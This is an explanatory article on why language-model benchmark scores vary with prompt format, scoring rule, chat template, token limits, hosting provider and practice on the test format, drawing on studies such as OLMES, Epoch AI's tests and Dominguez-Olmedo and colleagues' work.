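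On the questions suitable for free answers, the change of method also moved Gemma 3 27B and a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs considerably down the MMLU-Pro rankings, while several GPT models rose. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, leaving the best model in the 2025 study at about 60%. A test that seems saturated as multiple choice may therefore still separate models when the options are removed. The whole procedure cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to discuss.

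Chandak and colleagues had to remove more than half of the existing questions they wanted to convert to answer matching, because the questions were too vague without their options or had several correct answers. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. The researchers also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague reply or a list of possible answers. Until someone tests this, they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under answer matching.

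## Why the same benchmark gives the same open model different scores

Besides choosing between letters, option text and written answers, an evaluator has to choose the prompt wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the chat template, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's first message), the sampling settings and the token limit. If another company runs the model, the choice of company also matters. Most evaluators leave many of these decisions to the defaults of an evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, so two harnesses can produce quite different scores for the same model on the same questions.

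### The 2023 dispute over LLaMA and Falcon

In 2023 Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models called the Open LLM Leaderboard. After Falcon 40B appeared on it, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs that all claimed to run MMLU. Meta had adapted the original code from the benchmark's creators. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. HELM, from Stanford, was a third version. All three put five solved examples before each question, but they differed in other ways:

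| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Names the subject | Names the subject | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |
| Text it scores | The four letters | The model's own next token | Each letter followed by its option's text |
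| Chosen answer | Most probable of the four letters | Whatever the model writes | Most probable full option |

For the photosynthesis question, the original code checks whether B is more probable than A, C and D. HELM checks whether the model writes "B", so a model whose most probable token is "The" gets no credit. The harness compares the probability of "B. Carbon dioxide" with the probabilities of "A. Oxygen" and the other two full options.

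Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight base models:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
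| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon 40B came third with the original code and with HELM, but first with the harness. Falcon 7B rose from last place with the original code to fifth with the harness, ahead of LLaMA 7B.

The original code and HELM gave almost the same scores, even though HELM gives no credit when the model writes something other than a letter. With five examples to copy, these base models evidently almost always wrote a letter. The harness gave much lower scores to the strong LLaMA models and higher scores to the models that had scored near chance.

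The scoring rule is the most likely cause of the score differences. After writing a letter, a model can mostly copy the option's text from the prompt, but how easily it copies the text still affects the probability of the whole answer. A model may rank the letter B above A but still give "A. Oxygen" a higher total probability than the full B answer, because "Oxygen" is easier to copy. A weak model that cannot match letters to options may still give the right text a slightly higher probability, which would explain why the weakest models' scores rose. The harness also used a different prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the scoring rule, but the small differences between the other two prompts had little effect.

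None of the three scores for LLaMA 65B was a mistake. As Hugging Face pointed out, a team that had reproduced the model perfectly could have measured 48.8%, compared it with Meta's published score and concluded that its training had failed. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote the harness's MMLU test to follow the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

### Identical settings for every model

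Hugging Face built the leaderboard to make scores comparable. According to its article *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company's RLHF team had found it nearly impossible to reproduce published results, because developers reported scores without code and often chose the prompts that best suited their models. The leaderboard ran every model on the same questions, in the same order, with the same hardware and the same version of the harness. It tested more than 7,000 models in its first year.

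The leaderboard used a fixed version of the harness, but EleutherAI kept improving the harness, so people who installed a newer version got results that no longer matched the leaderboard. A harness score is therefore hard to reproduce without the version number.

Identical settings can also be unfair to some models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the leaderboard's software cut off a model's answer at the first colon. A model that began with "Let's work through this step by step:" would have been cut off before it could give a number. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but later did well on much harder maths problems.

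After about a year, Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks with harder ones, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, and worked with EleutherAI to add chat templates to the harness. It also rescaled the multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Rescaling scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 100 can change a ranking. Suppose model A scores 52% on a two-option test and 0% on a test with written answers, while model B scores 40% and 10%. Their plain averages are 26 and 25, so A is ahead. After rescaling, A's 52% becomes 4, and B's 40% counts as 0 because it is below chance. The averages are now 2 for A and 5 for B.

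On the new leaderboard's GPQA test, the base version of Llama 3 70B had a rescaled score of 19.67 and the instruct version only 4.92, or about 40% and 29% of questions right. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The same drop could also come from a mismatch between the test's format and the way the instruct model normally answers, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

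### OLMES and the choice of question format

Published results for ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, had the same problem as those for MMLU. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected scores for the same base models from several sources. The table shows three of the models, with scores under the paper's own standard in the last column.

| Model | Llama 2 paper: cloze, no examples | Open LLM Leaderboard: cloze, 25 examples | Llama 3 model card: letters, 25 examples | OLMES: better format, 5 examples |
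|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% | 59.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 60.2% | 78.6% | 79.3% |

Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored almost the same on the leaderboard but 11 points apart in Meta's model card. Both sources described the test as ARC-Challenge with 25 examples, so a reader could easily have put the two sets of numbers in one table.

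OLMES is a standard from Ai2 that tries to remove such choices. It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and specifies the exact prompt for each, with five hand-picked examples whose correct answers are spread across the letters. It also puts a space before each option letter so that the letter in the list is the same token as the letter in the answer. Evaluators use a fixed sample of 1,000 questions from any benchmark with more than 1,500, except MMLU, where they use all the questions and average the scores of the 57 subjects.

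The standard's most distinctive rule is to test each model with both lettered options and cloze scoring, then keep the higher score. Gu and colleagues based this rule on tests of 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models were near chance with letters but clearly above it with cloze scoring. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Keeping the higher score therefore shows the differences between weak models without understating what strong ones know.

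A model can also move from one group to the other during training. The April 2024 version of Ai2's OLMo 7B scored no better than guessing on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already improving. Its lettered score later rose well above its cloze score, which levelled off. A developer who tracked only the lettered version would have seen no progress and then a sudden jump, much of it due to the format.

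Because OLMES keeps the better of a model's cloze and letter scores, comparisons between models can mix the two formats. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Llama 2 7B's result comes from cloze scoring and Llama 2 13B's from letters. The higher of two noisy scores is also slightly too high on average, which matters most for models near chance. Keeping the better score is a reasonable compromise for measuring a model's performance in its best format, but it is less suitable for predicting how the model will do on a lettered exam.

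Gu and colleagues developed OLMES for base models. This version does not cover written answers or how to divide a prompt into chat messages, which are often the most important choices for instruct models.

### What the chat template setting changes

The chat template setting in EleutherAI's harness adds the model's special tokens and makes several other changes, according to the harness's *Chat Templates* page.

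The first concerns the delimiter, the text between the prompt and the answer. Without the template, the harness puts a space after "Answer:" and scores what follows, but with the template it omits the space because the marker for the assistant's turn already separates the prompt from the answer. The scored token can therefore change from a space plus B to B alone. As described in the previous section, such a change moved MMLU scores by a few points.

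The chat template also changes how the worked examples are presented. Without it, they form one continuous text that ends with the new question. With it, the harness can turn each example into an exchange, with the question in a user turn and the letter in an assistant turn, so the model appears to have already answered several questions with a single letter. The harness can also keep all the examples in one user message.

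An evaluator can also add a system prompt or a prefix such as "The answer is:". The prefix becomes the start of the model's reply if the chat template is used, as in prefilling, and the end of the prompt if it isn't. The difference between scores reported "with and without the chat template" may therefore include the effects of some of these other changes.

The hosting service can determine which scoring method an evaluator uses. The harness can score the probabilities of the answer letters only if the service accepts raw text. Many services accept only a list of chat messages, so the harness cannot run its usual version of MMLU on them. The evaluator then has to score written answers, which changes both the prompt and the scoring method.

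### Scores with and without the template

Since instruct models train with their chat templates, one might expect the template to raise their scores. Results from 2026 are mixed. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, used EleutherAI's harness to test open-weight models on 3,300 quiz questions in six languages. They gave no worked examples and compared the probabilities of the four answer options. These are some of the English results:

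| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 8B | 44% | 53% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 45% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 57% |
| Apertus 70B | 63% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50% | 37% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the largest changes are real. Qwen3.5 27B was 5 points ahead of Olmo 3.1 32B without the template but 17 points behind with it. Mosolova and Seddah concluded that the main trends were similar in both settings. This is true of their comparisons between languages and topics, but not of the ranking of individual models.

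The template may have hurt Qwen3.5 because the model normally begins its turn by reasoning. The harness scores the answer text immediately after the marker for the assistant's turn, where Qwen would rarely put an answer. The researchers did not test this explanation. Reading the models' written replies would be a simple way to check it.

A second set of results comes from maths problems in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues needed a reliable prompt for experiments on skipping and repeating a model's layers. They asked six models to write only the final answer, in a box, within 50 tokens. The prompt included one worked example, "What is 1+1?".

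Two tests applied the template differently. A test on 200 questions kept the prompt the same and put all of it, including the example, in a single user turn. A larger test on 10,000 questions used different wording and made the example a separate exchange, with its answer in an assistant turn.

| Model | 200 questions: plain text | 200 questions: template, one turn | 10,000 questions: plain text | 10,000 questions: template, separate turns |
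|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 34.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen1.5 MoE | 22.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 13.2% |

The template lowered the score in every comparison except one, but how much depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. With the template, Qwen3 32B almost never answered correctly in the first version, but in the second it scored higher than with plain text. A likely reason is that an earlier assistant turn containing only a boxed number gives the model a very clear example to copy. Without that turn, the model may start explaining and reach the 50-token limit. The wording and the grading program also differed between the two versions, so the placement of the example may not account for the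 whole change.

The worked example had large effects even in plain text. Without it, Qwen3 8B copied the placeholder "ANSWER" into the box in 44% of its replies, and Qwen2.5 3B left out the box in more than 99%. Adding the example ("What is 1+1?" and its answer) raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7% and Qwen2.5 3B's from 0.1% to 22.6%, though it could hardly have taught the models any mathematics.

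In *CaLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 also scored lower with its own chat format, averaging 0.21 on a group of eight tasks, compared with 0.31 with a plain-text layout borrowed from Alpaca. Some of the largest drops were on tasks with a strict answer form, including the multiple-choice test ScienceQA. On a second group of 19 tasks, the two formats had almost the same average, but this hid differences between tasks. The chat format did worse on tasks with longer answers and better on classification.

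These results show that an evaluator can't assume a model scores best with its chat template. They do not show that evaluators should avoid templates, because the maths test had a very short token limit and the quiz scores came from probabilities rather than written answers. The template raised Llama 3.3 70B's multiple-choice accuracy in a study described earlier, and people who chat with an instruct model nearly always use its template.

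### Prompts and sampling on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond, with its 198 four-option questions, is a simple test to run. Even so, Epoch AI found that four widely used programs all ran it differently:

| Program | Instruction to reason | Requested answer | System prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | No fixed form | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | Last line with "Answer:" and the letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
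| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | No | The option's letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | Last line with "Answer:" and the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The temperature controls how random the sampling is. A higher value makes unlikely tokens more common, and zero means greedy decoding.

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The size of the benchmark explains why. For a score p on n questions, the standard error of a single run is:

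SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.77 and n = 198, the standard error is 3 percentage points. If we treat the two runs as independent, their scores would have to differ by about 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The experiment rules out a very large effect of the prompt on this model. It doesn't rule out an effect of a few points, and many published rankings on GPQA Diamond depend on gaps of that size.

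Repeating a test with the same settings can also give a different result, even at a temperature of zero. Computers round their calculations, and the rounding can depend on how many prompts the hardware processes together. Westerhoff and colleagues describe how this can occasionally change one token, after which the rest of the answer may differ. In first-token or cloze scoring, rounding can change the chosen option only when two options are almost tied.

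Epoch AI considers the prompt a minor factor for modern reasoning models on simple tests like this one. That fits the previous examples, where the large effects came from models that had to answer at once or within a few words. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens to work out what the question requires before it answers.

### Token limits, reasoning modes and answer parsers

A limit on reply length can lower a score, just as a lack of knowledge can. Westerhoff and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B the plain-text maths prompt with three length limits. The table shows the results for the easiest and hardest of their five levels.

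| Token limit | Easiest: accuracy | Easiest: no boxed answer | Hardest: accuracy | Hardest: no boxed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.2% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 75.2% |
| 512 | 71.4% | 0.4% | 15.4% | 61.6% |
| 1,024 | 71.6% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 34.6% |

The 50-token limit lowered the model's score by about 8 points on easy problems and more than 31 on hard ones, because hard problems need more working. An evaluator who used that limit would have greatly overestimated how much the model's performance drops as problems get harder. Even 1,024 tokens were too few for a third of the hardest problems.

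Reasoning models need a much higher token limit. According to Epoch AI, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond. Users can also set this model's reasoning effort to one of three levels. A score reported without the level is incomplete, because the same weights can produce a different result at each level.

A model can score below chance if the answer parser, the rule that finds the chosen option in a reply, doesn't accept the reply's format. On Epoch AI's benchmarking site, Yi 34B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 both averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI explains that its program gives no credit unless the reply has the form "Answer:" followed by a letter.

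If at least 25% of the readable answers were right, then the program could read at most 60% of the replies, since 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. It would have rejected at least 40% of them because of their format. A score below chance makes the problem obvious, but the same failure in a stronger model might lower its score from 60% to 50% and go unnoticed.

### Hosting providers

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators pay a hosting company to run them. Several companies may offer the same model, and their versions do not always perform equally well. Epoch AI ran several open models from 2025 on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score varied between providers, some more than others.

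Much of the variation came from technical failures. Some providers refused requests because there were too many. Others returned empty replies, cut replies off before the token limit, or enforced a lower limit than they advertised. A few replies ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, the setting for reasoning effort did not reach Amazon's Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who used only Bedrock could have concluded that extra reasoning does not help gpt-oss.

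Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and, if it still failed, counted it as a wrong answer. This makes the differences between providers look larger than a careful evaluator would report, and Epoch AI itself normally repeats a test until the errors are gone. The scores fairly reflect what a customer of each provider would experience, but they are a poor measure of the model itself.

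Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this is common, because companies find and fix bugs in the weeks after a release. Evaluators want to publish results as early as possible, so they often test a new open model when its hosted versions are least reliable.

The interface between the evaluator's program and the model can also change the score. On tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one for chat models. This is an extreme case from a test with many steps, where interface problems can build up more than they would in a single multiple-choice question.

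Evaluators who run the model on their own hardware avoid the provider's errors, but they still have to choose the software and may use an outdated chat template. Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own hosted version as a reference. Evaluators often try several providers until one reproduces a known score. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it makes the final result less independent of the score it is supposed to check.

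### Developers' scores against independent tests

With so many settings to choose from, a developer could pick the ones that flatter its model. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by comparing developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own. It chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025. Four of them are open-weight models:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
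|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. For each model, it divided the difference between the two scores by its own standard error:

z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / SE

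A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would count as significant, but the largest was 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick. The developers' scores were higher for six of the eight models and lower for two, with an average difference of 0.7 points. This is good evidence against widespread inflation on GPQA Diamond and suggests that differences in settings often have little effect on strong models' total scores.

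The test could not detect small exaggerations. The standard error was 2.8 points, so Meta's score for Maverick would have needed to be 5.5 points too high for the difference to be significant. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and each developer's strongest model, which is usually the one that follows formats best.

Epoch AI's data also contain a larger mismatch. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. By the same formula, z would be 3.3. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because published benchmark results often omit the prompt and the temperature.

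Epoch AI's own tests are easier to check because it publishes the code for most of them and lets readers inspect individual replies. It gives every model the same instructions and an empty system prompt, and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. However, it uses each service's default temperature, so the tests do not hold every setting constant.

### Few benchmarks in common

Two developers' scores cannot be compared unless both report the same benchmark, and often they do not. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Ai2, mentioned when announcing models in 2025. It covers 139 releases, of which 94 are open-weight and another 10 are fully open source.

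The announcements for the 139 releases mentioned 231 different benchmarks, though 27 of the announcements mentioned none. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. About 85 were used by at least two developers. Very few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and the maths competition AIME 2025.

Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks less to measure models in a standard way than to tell a story of progress. The counts are compatible with this, but a developer might also choose an unusual benchmark because its model has an unusual purpose. The researchers looked only at press releases and blog posts, not at model cards or technical reports, where developers often publish longer tables. Those documents may therefore share more benchmarks than these figures suggest.

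The figures may also make the scores look more comparable than they are, because the researchers generally counted variants of a benchmark's scoring as one benchmark. Two announcements that mention GPQA Diamond count as a match even if one developer used a single run with a short token limit and the other averaged many runs at the highest reasoning effort.

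## How practice on the test format distorts comparisons between models

Even if evaluators agreed on every setting, a comparison could still mislead because one model may have practised lettered multiple-choice questions far more than another. This practice can raise a score without adding knowledge of the subject, and it usually happens before the evaluator downloads the model.

### Practice and leakage

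*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task", which covers any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. For example, a developer might add instruction data to the pretraining mix, rewrite web text as questions and answers, or try several data mixtures and keep the one that scores best on benchmarks.

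Leakage, also called contamination, means that the test questions are in the training data. If the photosynthesis question had leaked, a model could remember that the answer is B. A model that had trained on 100,000 other lettered questions would still need to know which gas plants take in, but it would be good at comparing options and replying with a letter. Deleting every copy of the test from the training data would prevent leakage but not this kind of practice.

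Researchers agree that training data should not include test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider practice on the test format acceptable, or at least unavoidable, because outsiders can rarely find out what a model was trained on.

### Instruction data in "base" models

From late 2023, developers' own reports began to describe base models that had already trained on instructions, although the word "base" suggests otherwise. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing candidates on benchmarks, which can favour test-like data even if nobody adds it on purpose.

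*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a small multilingual model, shows how much this can matter. It compares base and instruct versions of several small models on MMLU with lettered options and five solved examples:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 23.0% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | 31.2% | 45.6% |
| Gamayun 1.5B, before instruction data | 2.6 trillion | 29.0% | – |
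| Gamayun 1.5B, final | 2.6 trillion | 43.9% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 50.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 60.0% | 59.7% |

Gamayun's score rose by 15 points when its developers added instruction data late in pretraining, and by only 2.5 points in post-training. Gamayun's final base model scores almost 13 points higher than the base Llama 3.2 1B, but the instruct versions are less than one point apart. Someone comparing only the base models would conclude that Gamayun contained much more knowledge. Some of the 15 points may reflect added knowledge, because the developers also increased the share of mathematics and other high-quality text in that phase.

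The developers suggest that models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens learn the lettered format in pretraining, so instruction tuning adds little. But OLMo 2 has no gap after 4 trillion tokens and Llama 3.2 has a large one after 9 trillion, so the content of the data probably matters as well as the amount.

Gamayun's developers also openly practised for the format in post-training, a form of training on the test task that doesn't require leaked questions. They used another model to write about 380,000 multiple-choice questions, roughly 16% of the instruction-tuning data, and listed them as a "Synthetic MMLU dataset". They based the questions on documents from the pretraining data to avoid teaching new facts at this stage, and varied the labels and the form of the answer.

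### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of such practice on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU and on the school maths problems of GSM8K, with the same software and settings as Hugging Face's first leaderboard. They separated the models trained before November 2023 from those trained later, because developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining around that time.

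Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted a formula that takes this into account:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, and C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The chance score is r, and accuracy starts to rise above it at the point c. Beyond that point, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of C, at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average accuracy advantage at equal computation.

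Newer models led older ones by an estimated 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards, the difference on each benchmark was about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had often risen from chance to well above it, while the newer ones had gained comparatively little.

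The researchers also created a similar lead on purpose. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model that was large enough for the comparison. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

The result does not depend much on the exact cut-off date, since September 2023 and January 2024 gave similar results. It also held when the researchers favored the newer models by choosing the best of five learning rates for each. Models trained on both English and Chinese text had a similar lead over models trained mainly on English (9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K), which also disappeared after equal fine-tuning.

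### Rewriting ARC and HellaSwag with letters

Newer models could also have done better because MMLU questions had leaked into their training data. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which the leaderboard ran with cloze scoring. On these benchmarks, newer models had no significant lead at equal computation.

The researchers then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options. Newer models were now clearly ahead, by about as much as on MMLU. After all the models had been trained on the multiple-choice data, the lead disappeared again. The researchers also tried the reverse, scoring MMLU by the cloze method, and newer models lost their significant lead there too.

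Leaked answers should have helped with cloze scoring too, so this is good evidence that the newer models were mainly better at answering lettered questions. It does not completely rule out leakage, because a model might have memorised a copy of a test with its letters. That explanation is less plausible for HellaSwag, because evaluators had usually presented its questions without letters.

The cloze result also does not prove that newer models knew no more than older ones. Many MMLU questions make little sense without their answer options, so cloze scoring could hide a real difference in knowledge.

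### Instruct models and harder benchmarks

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem in 36 instruct and chat models, even though post-training had given all of them practice in following instructions. Newer models again had a substantial lead over older ones, although a smaller one than among base models, and giving every model equal fine-tuning again removed it.

They suggest that early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat lagged behind because their developers aimed to please users rather than score well on benchmarks. Meta's report on Llama 2 contained no benchmark results for the chat models. Later developers used post-training explicitly to raise benchmark scores. The label "instruct" is therefore also a poor guide to how much a model has practised a test format.

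The results were less uniform on the five harder benchmarks the researchers took from Hugging Face's second leaderboard. At equal computation, newer base models outperformed older ones on all five. Fine-tuning removed the lead on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test. On BIG-Bench Hard, it cut the lead by 40%, to 1.5 points, which was no longer significant. But it cut the lead by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, a maths benchmark, and both leads remained significant.

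Part of the reason may be that the practice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the lead after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Some of the newer models' advantage on these two benchmarks may still be real, since the estimated lead did not fall to zero.

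### Assumptions behind the causal reading

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also interpret their results causally. They assume that the period in which a model was trained can affect its accuracy through the amount of computation, through practice on the test task, or directly, through other changes such as better architectures. Nobody can observe how much practice a model has had, but fine-tuning all the models on the same data should equalize it. Any lead that newer models still have at equal computation is then the direct effect, and the part of the lead that disappears is the effect of practice.

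| Estimated effect, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through practice | 7.1 (standard error 1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Direct | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

This interpretation depends on fine-tuning after pretraining having much the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. As evidence, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their training compute and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time for MMLU and 74% for GSM8K. After the older models had been fine-tuned, it was right only 52% to 53% of the time, close to chance.

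The extra practice must also bring models to the point where more of it no longer helps. Otherwise, a model that had practised during pretraining would still be ahead after every model received the same amount. Older models caught up, which suggests that they had reached this point, at least on MMLU and GSM8K.

The estimates are also less precise for mathematics. The standard error on GSM8K is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a direct effect of about 6 points in either direction.

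It is also hard to tell what a model learns from practice. A model that trains on 600,000 maths problems may learn how to lay out an answer, but it may also get better at arithmetic. The causal analysis attributes both to training on the test task. It supports the claim that newer models led because of their training data, but not the stronger claim that they had merely learned a format. The ARC and HellaSwag experiment is better evidence for the role of format, because it changed only how the questions were presented.

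### Rankings after equal practice

Giving all 56 models the same fine-tuning changed their ranking considerably. The average model moved 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and the largest moves were 16 and 21 places. Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and the older Pythia models trained with the same amount of compute, and every Pythia model scored near chance on MMLU. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve of score against training compute.

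Practice also changed how suddenly ability seemed to appear as models grew, because much of the apparent jump had come from learning to answer lettered questions. Without practice, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² pretraining operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After practice on 64,000 questions, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M.

A later study, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned equal fine-tuning into a general testing method. They took 61 base and instruct models with up to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one separately for 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's own training set. They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

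τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 if two benchmarks rank every pair of models in the same order, and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time without fine-tuning and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest increases was for NQ-Open, a test with short written answers, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

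Zhang and colleagues argue that the method measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after adaptation to a task. One piece of evidence comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterward (average τ of 0.78), so fine-tuning seems to have revealed differences that were already there. For instruct models, τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting general text while improving their benchmark scores.

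Greater agreement doesn't prove that the measurement is better, though. If a developer has made a model especially good at medicine, training every competing model on thousands of medical questions may hide a strength that matters to users. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the average may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

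### Teaching only the format

Ideally, preparing models for a comparison of their knowledge would teach them only the answer format. In *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) tried to come close to this with OLMo-1B, a small base model that had not learned symbol binding. They fine-tuned ten pretraining checkpoints on 32,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets, either SciQ (science), SWAG (everyday situations) or an equal mixture of the two. The table shows the last checkpoint's accuracy, with the final two columns taken from the colour task described earlier.

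| Method | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | 4 colours | 10 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, no examples | 24.7% | 24.6% | 51.6% | 31% | 9% |
| Letters, three examples | 24.4% | 23.8% | 46.9% | 22% | 12% |
| Cloze | 46.1% | 39.8% | 73.4% | 97% | 97% |
| Letters, after SciQ | 58.3% | 33.5% | 52.2% | 100% | 99% |
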